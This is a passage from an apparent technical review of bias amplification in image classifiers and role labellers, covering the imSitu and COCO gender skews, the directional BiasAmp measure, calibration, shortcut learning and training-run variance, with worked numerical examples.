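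A model may be unsure because it has seen too few similar images in training, even when a photograph contains enough evidence for a human viewer to recognise both the gender and the activity. This often happens in imSitu because of the semantic sparsity that Yatskar and colleagues described. More training data can reduce this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty that arises when a cook's face is outside the frame.

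The effect on bias is less simple than for the other two kinds. In simulations by Leino and colleagues with equally common classes, the bias shrank as the training set grew from 100 to 500 to 1,000 examples. Under Proposition 1, equally common classes produce no bias, so this bias came from imperfect training. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) likewise shows how training can stay close to a "stereotypical" predictor that neglects the features of a minority.

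Hall and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 10% and 100% of a dataset. Accuracy rose steadily with more data, but amplification was highest at intermediate sizes. They suspect that a model with very little data picks up accidental patterns and never learns the skew it would otherwise amplify. Adding data to a very small dataset could therefore increase amplification before reducing it. However, they created artificial groups by inverting some of the images, and nobody has shown where imSitu would lie on such a curve.

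### Classifiers that keep the ratio on hard images

The reasoning so far suggests that a model that outputs only its top prediction should give the majority label to images it cannot tell apart. However, *Distributional Generalization* (Nakkiran and Bansal, 2020) found that classifiers that fit their training data perfectly often behave as if they were sampling labels, even though they too output only their top prediction.

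In their main experiment, they sorted the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes, into animals and objects, then relabelled 30% of the cats as objects. The most accurate rule would classify every cat as an animal, since 70% of the cats kept that label. They trained a large network until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones. On new photographs, it classified about 30% of the cats as objects and made few such errors on other animals, although the training labels did not identify which animals were cats.

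The nearest-neighbour method, a simpler classifier, helps to explain this. It gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. If 30% of the training cats have the label "object", about 30% of new cats will have such a cat as their nearest neighbour. The method therefore roughly preserves the overall proportions, though which cats get the wrong label is largely accidental. Nakkiran and Bansal prove this result for the nearest-neighbour method under mild conditions and think that large networks are local in a similar way.

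For other classifiers it is a conjecture. Let $L(x)$ be any way of sorting images that the same type of model could learn accurately, such as "cat" or "not cat". If $y$ is the true label and $f(x)$ is the prediction, they conjecture that

$$(L(x), f(x)) \approx (L(x), y)$$

Within each group defined by $L$, each label appears about as often in the predictions as in the data. If a network could reliably recognise cooking, it should predict a woman in about 67% of cooking photographs, even if it often got individual cooks wrong.

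Nakkiran and Bansal's other experiments show the pattern without added errors in the labels. AlexNet, an early image network, was right on only 56.5% of ImageNet photographs overall but recognised 98.4% of dogs as dogs. Terriers make up 22.4% of the dogs, and AlexNet labelled 20.9% of the dogs as terriers. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, classifiers with error rates from 9% to 41% all predicted the classes in roughly the right proportions. Nakkiran and Bansal also trained a network to predict a difficult attribute of celebrity portraits. It was 80% accurate, and its predictions kept roughly the right relationship to other attributes that such a network can recognise.

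Theoretical work has since explained part of this. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) introduced the term "tempered overfitting" for cases where a classifier fits incorrect training labels and its errors on new data grow with the share of incorrect labels. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proved that this occurs in a simple network with a single input, and *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proved it for randomly chosen deep networks with a simplified kind of unit. *Deep lifts* (2026) notes that earlier proofs did not cover incorrect labels in general or deep networks with continuous weights, the kind people use. These results also concern the overall error rate, while the conjecture is about which images the model gets wrong.

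Two common ways of improving accuracy remove this exception and bring back the majority choice. The first is stopping training before the network has fit all its labels. If a network doesn't reproduce the 30% on its training cats, there is no reason to expect it to do so on new ones. The second is using an ensemble, which combines the votes of many classifiers. If each classifier labels a hidden cook "woman" with a probability of 67%, the majority vote of a large ensemble will almost always be "woman".

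The imSitu role labeller appears to fall outside the exception. Taori and Hashimoto trained a CRF with a ResNet-18 image network and looked at verbs for which 60% to 80% of the agents in the data are women. Women were about 70% of the agents in those images and 90% of the predictions. They stopped training when accuracy on separate images stopped improving, so the model had probably not fit all its training labels. The conjecture also requires the model to recognise the activity reliably, and the baseline CRF's low verb accuracy suggests that it does not do so for many imSitu verbs. Taori and Hashimoto did not test either explanation by training the same labeller until it fit every label.

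## Telling errors about gender from errors about the activity

The share of women among predicted cooks can rise because the model labels some men who cook as women or because it fails to recognise cooking when a man does it. The 2017 score doesn't distinguish between these errors. Wang and Russakovsky count this as one of three flaws in the score, and they propose a measure that scores each kind of error separately.

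An invented test set of 250 photographs shows the problem. It has 100 photographs of women and 150 of men, about the ratio in imSitu. Sixty of the women and 30 of the men are cooking. One model recognises every activity but labels 15 of the male cooks as women. Another gets every gender right but fails to recognise that 18 of the male cooks are cooking.

| Number of photographs | True labels | Model with gender errors | Model with activity errors |
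|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, cooking | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| Man, cooking | 30 | 15 | 12 |
| Woman, not cooking | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Man, not cooking | 120 | 120 | 138 |
| Women's share of cooks | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

Both models score 0.167 on the 2017 measure, but their errors need different remedies. Answering "person" instead of guessing gender would remove every error made by the model that mislabels men's gender, but none made by the model that fails to recognize when men are cooking.

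### Ovens and the surplus of men

The 2017 score classes an object as leaning towards men if men make up more than half of the people pictured with it. But COCO has about 2.5 men for every woman, so an object unrelated to gender would appear with men about 70% of the time. Men make up 56% of the people pictured with ovens, so the score classes ovens as leaning towards men, even though this is a smaller share than for most things in the dataset.

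Wang and Russakovsky correct for this by comparing how often men and ovens appear together with how often they would if they were unrelated. The actual figure is 1.03% of images and the expected figure is 1.29%, so ovens are associated with women. In the 2017 model's predictions, the men's share for ovens fell by 0.10, to about 46%. This strengthened the association between women and ovens, but the 2017 metric scored it as −0.10, a reduction in bias.

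The error can be much larger. Suppose 30 of 90 men and 20 of 30 women do an activity. Women are twice as likely to do it, but men are 60% of the people doing it. A model that labels every woman and no man as doing the activity exaggerates the stereotype as much as possible, but the 2017 score for it is −0.6.

Across COCO as a whole, removing the surplus lowers the share of objects that lean towards men from 86.6% to roughly four in ten. The surplus also helps to explain the amplification that Zhao and colleagues found. Their COCO model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. If that excess of 4.4 points were the same for every object, it would raise the amplification score for the 86.6% of objects above the cut-off and lower it for the rest, for a net increase of about 0.032, most of the 0.040 they measured. Much of the COCO result may therefore come from a general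 tendency to label people as men, which would explain why adjusting the gender threshold removed nearly all of the amplification.

Cooking in imSitu leans towards women with or without the correction. Men make up 59% of the people in the version of imSitu that Zhao, Andrews and Xiang used, so the correction would change the direction of the lean only for verbs with a men's share between 50% and 59%, and cooking's is 33%.

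### Counting only one side

The remaining flaw is that the 2017 score measures only the share of the gender above the cut-off. Suppose 40 of 50 women and 10 of 50 men are cooking, and two models each make ten errors, all in line with the stereotype. The first misses all 10 male cooks, which raises the women's share of cooks from 0.8 to 1, for a score of 0.2. The second labels the 10 women who aren't cooking as cooks, which raises the share only to 50/60, or 0.833, for a score of 0.033.

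With three or more groups, the score can miss amplification altogether. In another example from Wang and Russakovsky, only one of three groups is above the cut-off. The model labels that group correctly but exaggerates the tendencies of the other two, and the score is zero.

### The directional measure

Their replacement keeps the idea of comparing predictions with the data, but changes what it compares. In the notation used earlier for the 2017 score, it is

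$$\text{BiasAmp}_{\rightarrow}=\frac{1}{|G||O|}\sum_{g\in G,\;o\in O}\left[y_{go}\,\Delta_{go}+(1-y_{go})(-\Delta_{go})\right]$$

The indicator $y_{go}$ records whether gender $g$ and activity $o$ go together in the data. It is 1 if

$$P(A_g=1,\,T_o=1)>P(A_g=1)\,P(T_o=1)$$

and 0 otherwise. This is the test that moved ovens from men to women.

The change $\Delta_{go}$ has two versions, one for each direction:

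- For activity-to-gender amplification (T→A), $\Delta_{go}=P(\hat{A}_g=1\mid T_o=1)-P(A_g=1\mid T_o=1)$. Among photographs that really show cooking, it compares how many people the model labels as women with how many are women.
- For gender-to-activity amplification (A→T), $\Delta_{go}=P(\hat{T}_o=1\mid A_g=1)-P(T_o=1\mid A_g=1)$. Among photographs that really show women, it compares how often the model predicts cooking with how often they are cooking.

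Each version holds one true label fixed and lets only the other vary, so an error about gender can't be counted as an error about the activity. The bracket in the sum makes every change that matches the stereotype positive. If cooking is associated with women, an increase for women counts as amplification, and so does a decrease for men.

In the table above, women and cooking appear together in 60 of 250 photographs (0.24), more than the 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144 expected if they were unrelated, so $y$ is 1 for women. By the same test, $y$ is 0 for men, so the formula flips the sign of any change for men. The model with gender errors labels 75 of the 90 cooks as women instead of 60, a change of +0.167 for women and −0.167 for men. After the sign flip, the average is 0.167 for T→A and zero for A→T. The model with activity errors predicts cooking for 12 of the 150 men instead of 30, a change of −0.12,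 which becomes +0.12. Nothing changes for women, so the average is 0.06 for A→T and zero for T→A. The two models with ten errors both have an A→T score of 0.1.

Unlike the 2017 score, however, the directional measure requires the true gender or activity of every test image. Wang and Russakovsky also warn against reading the arrows as causal, since an arrow shows only which label the formula holds fixed.

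Later researchers have often used the A→T direction, which doesn't require the model to predict anyone's group. *From Global to Local* (2025) applied it to models that answer questions about images, and *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) adapted it to check whether automated scoring exaggerates the gap between English learners and other students.

### Where the keyboard error came from

The men's share for keyboards rose by 13 points in the 2017 predictions, either because keyboards led the model to predict "man" or because men led it to report keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky checked both explanations. Among photographs containing a keyboard, the model labelled 78% of people as men, though only 70% were. Among photographs of men, it reported a keyboard in 0.20%, though 0.32% contained one. Because the model reported too few keyboards near men, they conclude that the error came from predicting gender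 rather than from detecting objects.

The gender guess explains 8 of the 13 points, though. The other 5 depend on which photographs the model labelled as containing a keyboard. Wang and Russakovsky report the detection rate only for men. If the model missed women's keyboards even more often, the object detector also contributed.

The paper also advises against comparing the sizes of scores across the two directions, and the same figures show why. On balance, the model missed more than a third of the keyboards near men, but this moves the A→T rate by only 0.0012 because keyboards are rare in photographs of men. The 8-point error about gender moves the T→A rate by 0.08. Scores are comparable only within one direction and one dataset.

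### Hiding the person

In the masking experiment mentioned earlier, Wang and Russakovsky used the same 66 COCO objects as the 2017 study. For each of the three conditions, they trained five VGG16 networks to predict the person's gender and the objects, which take the place of the activity.

| Mean over 66 objects | People visible | Noisy mask | Full mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity-to-gender (T→A) | 0.0267 | 0.0425 | 0.0491 |
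| Gender-to-activity (A→T) | 0.0009 | −0.0042 | −0.0051 |

The T→A score nearly doubled when people were masked, while the A→T score fell slightly. The 2017 score also rose, so anyone using it alone would conclude that masking people worsens amplification in general.

Wang and Russakovsky set the decision threshold on separate images so that the predicted share of men matched the share in the data. This kept a model from labelling every hidden person a man, so a general shift towards predicting "man" doesn't explain the rise. With the person hidden, the model relied more on the surrounding objects to decide between "woman" and "man".

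The 95% confidence intervals for the noisy and full masks overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that a full mask is worse than a noisy one. The evidence is for a difference between visible and hidden people. The results for single objects, in percentage points with their intervals over the five runs, show how uneven that difference is:

| Object (T→A) | People visible | Noisy mask | Full mask |
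|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | 1.6 ± 3.4 | 17.4 ± 4.5 | 31.2 ± 6.7 |
| Cat | 2.4 ± 2.1 | 10.0 ± 2.4 | 20.0 ± 1.8 |
| Oven | 7.7 ± 1.7 | 10.7 ± 3.0 | 13.1 ± 1.5 |
| Fork | 7.7 ± 1.3 | 7.5 ± 1.7 | 6.2 ± 0.6 |
| Spoon | −2.9 ± 2.8 | −10.9 ± 4.8 | −15.3 ± 4.1 |

For keyboards and cats, all three intervals are separate. For ovens, only the intervals for the visible and fully masked conditions are clearly separate. The score for forks hardly changed, and the score for spoons moved against the stereotype. From the visible to the fully masked condition, the score rose for 42 of the 66 objects and fell for 24. Keyboards alone account for a fifth of the average rise.

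A positive score doesn't show which gender the models over-predicted. Men make up 70% of the people pictured with keyboards, almost exactly their share in COCO overall, so the formula could treat keyboards as associated with either men or women. A rise of 31 points from 70% would take the men's share past 100%. Unless the test photographs have a smaller share of men at keyboards, the models with full masks were labelling hidden people at keyboards as women.

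Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, repeated the experiment with a newer model, a vision transformer trained on COCO images of 12 objects that weren't too strongly skewed. T→A was −0.0227 with people visible, 0.0097 with part of the person masked, 0.0188 with the whole outline masked, and 0.0601 with a box covering the person. The last increase suggests that the outline itself carries information about gender, which the full mask in the 2021 experiment left in place. They also estimated that the share of each gender prediction that came from pixels outside the person grew from 38% to 52%, which is more direct evidence of reliance on the background than the score alone.

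In both studies the models were trained on masked images, so they could learn to rely on objects. A deployed model is more often trained on images of visible people and then given one in which the person is hidden. Nair and colleagues came closer to this case when they gave masked photographs to the captioning model BLIP without retraining it on them. The directional measure also rose in that test, from 0.0041 to 0.0108.

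Unmasked photographs provide evidence for the other direction. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang grouped COCO images by how large the person appears and found that A→T amplification increases with that size, with a correlation of 0.89. When the person takes up more of the image, the model has more gender cues to use in predicting the objects.

### What the averages hide in imSitu

On imSitu, average amplification is close to zero on the directional measure. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang trained an ordinary image classifier, without a CRF, to predict gender, verbs and whether a scene was indoors. It scored 0.025 on the 2017 measure, but −0.003 for T→A and zero to three decimal places for A→T. Tokas and colleagues tested nine classifiers on 205 imSitu activities, and all had slightly negative A→T scores, between −0.0005 and −0.0017. These scores are larger than they look, because the average activity accounts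 for only about 0.005 of each gender's photographs. They are probably negative in part because a model that often picks the wrong verb spreads both women and men across other activities, which dilutes the skew.

Unlike the 2017 CRF, these models don't score gender and activity jointly, so their results don't contradict the finding for cooking. But the results suggest that a classifier tested on imSitu can have a positive score on the 2017 metric without amplifying the stereotype on average in either direction.

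An average near zero can also hide large changes. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang balanced imSitu so that each verb appeared about equally often with women and men, and got a T→A score of 0.007. When they ignored the signs of the changes, the score rose to 0.119, because changes towards the stereotype for some verbs had cancelled changes away from it for others.

They argue that negative values aren't necessarily good either. Women are 52% of the people typing in imSitu, so a negative score there means that the model underpredicts women among people typing. They therefore prefer a version based on absolute differences, for which zero is the ideal. Tokas and colleagues point out that this version can't distinguish a model that strengthens a stereotype from one that weakens it. It also adds up chance differences between the training and test photographs, so even a model without errors would score above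 zero. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang recommend reporting both versions, which avoids the worst misreadings.

The signed measure fails when the data is balanced, with every activity appearing equally often with women and men. No activity is then associated with either gender, the changes for women and men cancel, and the score is always zero.

### What the training ratio is worth as a standard

All these measures compare a model's predictions with the labels of its dataset. A model that labels every photograph correctly scores zero under the directional measure, whether women are 67% of the cooks or 99%. A score of zero means only that the model added nothing to the bias of the data. Hall and colleagues, who chose the measure for their own experiments, note that such a score doesn't mean the predictions are unbiased.

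The approach depends on having labels that the model should match. Wang and Russakovsky scored FitBERT, a language model that fills in missing words, to show how much the results depend on the reference. They gave it short sentences about 32 occupations, such as "she is a new cook", with either the pronoun or the occupation left out. A missing word has no correct answer, so they had to choose what to compare the model's probabilities with. Every row below uses the same model outputs for "he" and "she".

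| Reference for "he" and "she" | Occupation sways pronoun (T→A) | Pronoun sways occupation (A→T) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.1368 ± 0.0226 | 0.0084 ± 0.0054 |
| Counts from Wikipedia | 0.0372 ± 0.0307 | −0.0002 ± 0.0043 |
| US labour statistics, 2016 | −0.1254 ± 0.0026 | −0.0089 ± 0.0054 |

FitBERT looks strongly biased when compared with equal shares of men and women, but it appears to weaken the stereotype when compared with the actual workforce. The negative score in the second comparison hides the model's overall preference for "he". This preference counts as amplification in occupations with mostly men and as a reduction in those with mostly women, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

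For cooking in imSitu, the result depends just as much on the choice of reference. The CRF predicted women 84% of the time, 17 points above their share in the training data and 34 points above an equal split. Neither comparison uses the share of women among people who actually cook. If the workers who labelled imSitu guessed a half-hidden cook's gender from the kitchen, a model that makes the same guess counts as accurate and scores zero for bias.

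*Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) compares predictions with the labels of the test images. This removes the effect of differences between the training and test sets, but it doesn't make the labels more reliable.

Researchers must also decide what an unbiased dataset would look like. Tokas and colleagues give the example of 200 men and 100 women applying for jobs, with 50 men and 25 women succeeding. By the directional measure, these data are unbiased, because the success rate is 25% for both. A measure based on equal numbers would show a bias towards men. Tokas and colleagues think equal rates are the better standard for hiring, and equal numbers for something like whether people appear indoors or outdoors. Using equal rates means accepting that men outnumber women in imSitu and COCO, which is itself a skew in the data. The 2017 rule is stricter in this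 respect, because its cut-off is one half despite that skew.

### How much the score changes when the model is retrained

Ordinary training optimizes a model for accuracy, so much of its other behaviour can vary by chance between training runs. To show why fairness scores need confidence intervals, Wang and Russakovsky trained three kinds of image network five times each on celebrity portraits, to predict whether a person was young or had a big nose. The ranking of the networks by precision was consistent, but their A→T scores varied so much between runs that the intervals overlapped, and the experiment couldn't show which network was fairer. They also surveyed 48 fairness papers from major conferences and found that 25 gave no error bars for a fairness score.

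In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) traced most of this variation to the order in which a model receives its training examples. They trained small networks 50 times on census data. Changing only the order produced almost the full spread of fairness scores, while changing only the initial weights produced little. The examples a model saw last have a strong effect on it, and its predictions are least stable for groups with few examples. Men who cook are such a group in imSitu, so predictions for them should vary more between runs than predictions for women who cook.

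An interval based on a single model can miss the variation between training runs. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recogniser six times, changing only the random seed. On test recordings similar to the training data, the six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. For Black speakers, the group with the most errors, they spanned 4.68 points. The usual interval, which comes from resampling the test recordings for one model, was 1.76 points wide. The effect of the seed shrank when they used a larger and more varied set of training data, so the size of the gap won't carry over directly to images.

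The 2017 average for imSitu is probably not an accident of its single training run. When Zhao, Andrews and Xiang trained their imSitu classifier five times, the interval around its 2017 score of 0.025 was only ±0.001. Results for single objects are much less stable. Even with five models, the interval for keyboards under a full mask was nearly ±7 points.

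## How training skews the model's probabilities

A role labeller has to give one answer per image, so it can amplify a stereotype even when its probabilities are accurate. Jia and colleagues tested whether this forced choice explains all of the amplification. They retrained the CRF on imSitu and measured the skew in its posterior distribution, before it chose any labels. The posterior was already more skewed than the training data, by 0.032 on average, so part of the amplification must arise in training.

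### Amplification before the model chooses a label

The 2017 bias score counts predicted labels. Jia and colleagues replace each count with a sum of probabilities. For a verb $v$, the score towards men is

$$B(v)=\frac{\sum_i p(v,\text{man}\mid i)}{\sum_i\left[p(v,\text{man}\mid i)+p(v,\text{woman}\mid i)\right]}$$

Here $p(v,\text{man}\mid i)$ is the total probability the model gives, for image $i$, to all situations with verb $v$ and a man as agent. The verb's amplification is $B(v)$ minus men's share in the training data, with the sign reversed for verbs that lean towards women.

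Three photographs with invented probabilities show how this differs from counting top predictions.

| Photograph | Woman cooking | Man cooking | Baking | Top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Woman cooking |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Woman cooking |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Baking |

The probabilities add up to 1.2 for women cooking and 0.8 for men cooking, so women make up 60% of the cooks in the posterior, compared with 100% in the top predictions. The third photograph counts a little towards the posterior score, although its top prediction is a different activity.

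On imSitu, the top predictions had an average amplification of 0.097. About a third of this was already in the model's probabilities, and choosing a single label added the rest. This is consistent with the result of a correction that removed nearly all of the amplification from the probabilities but left 0.067, about two thirds of the original amount, in the top predictions.

For 109 activities (about half), the gender share in the posterior differed from the share in the training data by more than 0.05, compared with 173 activities in the top predictions. These counts are weaker evidence than the averages, because chance alone can push many activities outside the margin.

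The figure of 0.097 is also more than twice the 0.042 that Zhao and colleagues measured on the test images with the same kind of CRF. Jia and colleagues don't comment on the difference. It is far larger than the sampling error of about 0.005, so the two teams probably trained their models differently.

Image generators show a similar skew, which can change after training. Diffusion models make a picture by removing noise in steps. In *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), models trained on digits whose colours were related to their class weakened the link between colour and digit when they used few steps and strengthened it when they used many.

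### From matching the labels to overconfidence

As noted earlier, maximum-likelihood training should make the shares in the posterior match the data. The reason lies in the offsets $b_x$. For a triple $x$, such as "cooking, agent, woman", the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to its offset is

$$\sum_i\left(\mathbf{1}[x\in S_i]-p(x\mid i)\right)$$

where the first term is 1 if image $i$ has that label and 0 otherwise. At the best fit the slope is zero. The probabilities of "woman cooking", summed over the training images, then equal the number of training images with that label. The same is true for "man cooking", so the posterior should reproduce the women's share exactly. In practice the match is only approximate, because each image has three annotations and the training objective also penalises large weights.

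A match isn't guaranteed on new images, and Jia and colleagues measured the posterior on the test set. They also found that as training continued and the model began to overfit, improving on the training images but not on new ones, its posterior became more "peaky", with more probability on a single answer. They suspect this is one of the main causes of the amplification and that regularisation may also contribute, but they left the question open.

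Overconfidence can introduce amplification into a model's probabilities without changing any of its top predictions. For example, a calibrated model might assign "woman" a probability of 67% for photographs of cooks that give no evidence of gender. If overfitting doubles the difference between the scores for "woman" and "man", the probability rises to 0.67² / (0.67² + 0.33²), or 80%. If the difference triples, it rises to 89%. The women's share in the posterior rises too, towards the 100% that women already have in the top predictions.

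*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains why ordinary training makes networks overconfident. Most classifiers train on cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still reduce this loss by becoming more confident. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) points out that the network can do this by enlarging its weights, which widens the differences between scores.

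In one experiment by Guo and colleagues, a 110-layer network's error on new photographs fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse. Stopping training when accuracy is highest therefore doesn't prevent overconfidence. Deeper and wider networks were also less well calibrated, as were networks with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though Guo and colleagues don't claim to have shown that these factors cause the problem.

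### Ambiguous images and confident models

A model can assign a high probability to one gender even when the image contains almost no evidence of gender. Suppose a role labeller answers "person" whenever neither gender has a probability of at least 80%. If the cook in a photograph is hidden and a calibrated model gives "woman" a probability of 67%, the labeller correctly answers "person". Overfitting could raise that probability to 89%, and the labeller would then answer "woman" even though the photograph is just as ambiguous.

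The training labels encourage overconfidence. If an annotator labelled a half-hidden cook "woman", the training loss is lowest when the model gives that label a probability of 100%, however little of the cook the image shows.

*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared eight image classifiers with the votes of human annotators on two datasets. CIFAR-10H has labels from 51 people for each small photograph of an animal or vehicle, and FER+ has up to ten judgements of the emotion on each face. On 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images and 33.5% of the FER+ images, the annotators disagreed but all eight classifiers gave the same answer.

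The CIFAR-10H figure probably overstates the problem, because it counts a single dissenting vote out of 51 as disagreement. Without this cut-off, the relationship between a model's uncertainty and the amount of human disagreement is still only weak to moderate. Their rank correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.55, where 1 would mean that both order the images identically.

Role labellers also do badly on images that people find ambiguous. Sanders, Kriz and colleagues (2022), in *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*, took frames from online videos and asked people how sure they were of the event. They gave frames of parades and protests to three role labellers that choose among imSitu's 504 verbs. The labellers named the right verb in 52% to 59% of frames when people were 80–100% sure, but in only 22% to 25% when they were 60–80% sure.

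In that second set of frames, the right verb was still among the labellers' first ten guesses 72% to 82% of the time. The labellers often found suitable verbs but ranked them too low. In such cases, a small influence from another cue, such as the person's gender, could decide which verb comes first, though Sanders and colleagues did not test this.

### A controlled study with inverted images

Causes are hard to vary one at a time in photographs of people, so Hall and colleagues created artificial groups in standard image collections. They randomly divided each collection's classes into "positive" and "negative", then inverted the colours of some images. The class label corresponds to the activity in imSitu, and inversion corresponds to gender.

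Hall and colleagues set the skew with a number $\epsilon$, inverting a fraction $1/2-\epsilon$ of the positive images and $1/2+\epsilon$ of the negative ones. At $\epsilon=0.3$, for example, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones. They trained 20 networks for most settings and used the directional measure to see how much inversion influenced the predicted label.

Amplification was zero when the data had no skew, and it grew with $\epsilon$ over most of the range. On Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it returned to zero at $\epsilon=0.5$, where inversion fully determines the label and the skew cannot grow. On CIFAR-100, a set of more varied photographs, it peaked earlier and was negative at $\epsilon=0.5$. Hall and colleagues suspect the networks sometimes failed to recognise inversion in these photographs. A separate classifier recognised it in 96%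 of them, compared with 100% of the clothing pictures.

Hall and colleagues varied the network's depth from 8 to 110 layers, its width from 4 to 64 channels in the first layer, and its weight decay from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-2}$. Amplification was lowest at intermediate values and higher at both ends. They suggest that a small network can learn only the easiest feature, inversion, while a large network can also learn the content of the image but still uses inversion to become more confident.

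Amplification was lowest at a weight decay of $5.2\times10^{-4}$, but accuracy was highest at $1.9\times10^{-4}$.

Hall and colleagues also tested whether overconfident models amplify more. They used the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The link was weak:

- Among larger networks, calibration error and amplification rose together, but among smaller ones amplification fell as calibration error rose.
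- As the training set shrank, calibration error kept rising, while amplification rose and then fell.
- A stronger skew in the data made the task easier and reduced calibration error, but it usually increased amplification.

These results don't rule out Jia and colleagues' explanation. Hall and colleagues measured amplification in the top predictions, which stay the same if a model only becomes more confident in the answers it already gives. A direct test would have to measure amplification in the posterior.

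### Networks learn the easy cue first

Amplification also changed greatly during training. Hall and colleagues followed 50 networks trained on CIFAR-100 at $\epsilon=0.3$. Amplification was highest early on and declined as accuracy improved, then rose slightly each time the training schedule reduced the learning rate, the size of the network's weight adjustments.

The early networks were accurate on images that fit the skew and very inaccurate on the others. They relied mainly on inversion, which alone would give the right label for 80% of the images.

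Hall and colleagues then swapped the two roles, so that networks predicted whether an image was inverted and the image's content defined the group. Early in training, the predictions were now less skewed than the data, but most of this difference later disappeared. The early peak therefore depends on the group being easier to recognise than the label.

Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, derived this order of learning mathematically for a linear classifier. In their data, one feature follows the true rule, and another is a shortcut that is usually but not always right. The times needed to learn the two are roughly

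$$\tau_{\text{shortcut}}=\frac{1}{\eta(v+\Delta)},\qquad \tau_{\text{rule}}=\frac{1}{\eta\Delta}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $v$ measures how far apart the two groups are and $\Delta$ is the spread within each group. In their main example, $v$ is 16 and $\Delta$ is 0.1, so the classifier learns the shortcut about 160 times faster than the rule. The shortcut alone gives the right answer for 90% of the examples. Later in training, the classifier drops it and follows the true rule almost perfectly.

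This theory can explain the early peak but not the effects of overfitting, because it assumes that every training step uses a new example. Jain and colleagues also trained small networks on altered MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. In some runs, one group had lower error early in training and the other had lower error later.

According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), early training raises the loss on minority examples, which contradict the shortcut, if the shortcut's strength multiplied by its correlation with the label exceeds the strength of the true signal. If 80% of examples fit the shortcut, as in the inverted images at $\epsilon=0.3$, the correlation is 0.6. The shortcut would then have to be more than about 1.7 times as strong as the true signal for this to happen.

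A network may need much more training to learn about the minority. Bachoc and colleagues split the training loss into a majority part and a minority part. They call a model that minimises only the majority part a stereotypical predictor. If the minority is small, this model's weights are very close to those of a model that fits both groups, and the loss slopes so gently between the two that training is slow. In a test with a minority of about 3%, the weights of the two models differed by 0.6%, but getting from one to the other took 469 passes through the training data.

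They also removed images from one CIFAR-10 class and measured how much more training a network needed, after reaching 90% accuracy overall, to reach 90% on that class. ResNet-18 needed 292% more training when the class kept 1% of its images, 164% more at 10%, 113% more at 30% and no more at 80%. Larger networks generally needed less extra training. In imSitu, cooking has about half as many men as women, so the delay might be modest, while tuning, with 88% men, is closer to the 10% case. The comparison is rough because the less common gender in an imSitu activity is not a separate class.

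Underrepresentation also amplifies bias outside image recognition. *BRIDGE the Gap* links amplification in automated scoring to training that gives too little weight to English learners, who are a small group. The score gap widens when a model gives English learners too many low scores and other students too many high ones.

Bachoc and colleagues warn that early stopping, which might help avoid overconfidence, and small networks tend to produce stereotypical predictors. Hall and colleagues recommend measuring amplification on separate images while choosing the network, the weight decay and the length of training. This requires group labels for those images.

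### Blending a group image with a class image

Colour inversion is easy to see, so it could not show what happens when a group is hard to recognise. That was the purpose of the blended images described earlier, which Hall and colleagues made from pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs:

$$I=\eta I_{\text{group}}+(1-\eta)I_{\text{class}}$$

In this formula $\eta$ is the weight of the group photograph, not the learning rate. Changing $\eta$ made the group easier or harder to see without changing how well the group predicted the class. Hall and colleagues trained 20 networks for each combination of visibility and skew.

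The two extremes show why amplification was negative when the class photograph dominated and positive when the group photograph was much clearer. For example, 80% of the images in a group might be positive.

At $\eta=0$ the network receives no information about group membership, so it makes errors at the same rate in both groups. If it is right 90% of the time, then in a group that is 80% positive in the data, it labels 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of members positive, which is 6 points too few. At $\eta=1$ the network receives only group membership, so its most accurate prediction is "positive" for every member of that group, which is 20 points too many.

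At this second extreme, the model makes the same majority choice as it does for hidden cooks, and even a perfectly trained network would do so. The blending experiment therefore shows that relative visibility matters, but it does not separate the effect of training from that of weak evidence.

Hall and colleagues used only two classes and two groups, so it is uncertain how far their result applies to role labellers. They say further work is needed to see whether the findings hold with more classes or groups.

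### Too much weight on weak cues

Leino and colleagues traced part of the bias to training that gives weak features too much weight. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's weights in small steps, does this when there are few training examples, even if both labels are equally common.

They demonstrated this with artificial data in which each of the two classes had one strong feature. Many weak features also pointed towards class 1, averaging 1 in that class and 0 in the other. In one set of simulations the weak features had ten times the variance of the strong ones, so the best classifier would give each weak feature a tenth of the weight of a strong one. The trained classifiers gave them more than that, and the excess shrank as the training set grew.

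If the weak features get too much weight while the cut-off between the classes stays the same, the scores of class 1 move further above the cut-off. The average score of class 0 does not change, because its weak features average zero, but its scores spread out, so more of them land above the cut-off. Both changes make the classifier label more examples as class 1.

In photographs of kitchens, the weak features might be pans, counters and aprons, each slightly more common in pictures of women. imSitu seems to have the right conditions for this problem, since it has about 150 training images per verb. Roughly 50 would show men cooking, yet the CRF fits more than a thousand parameters for "cooking, agent, man". However, Leino and colleagues did not test a role labeller.

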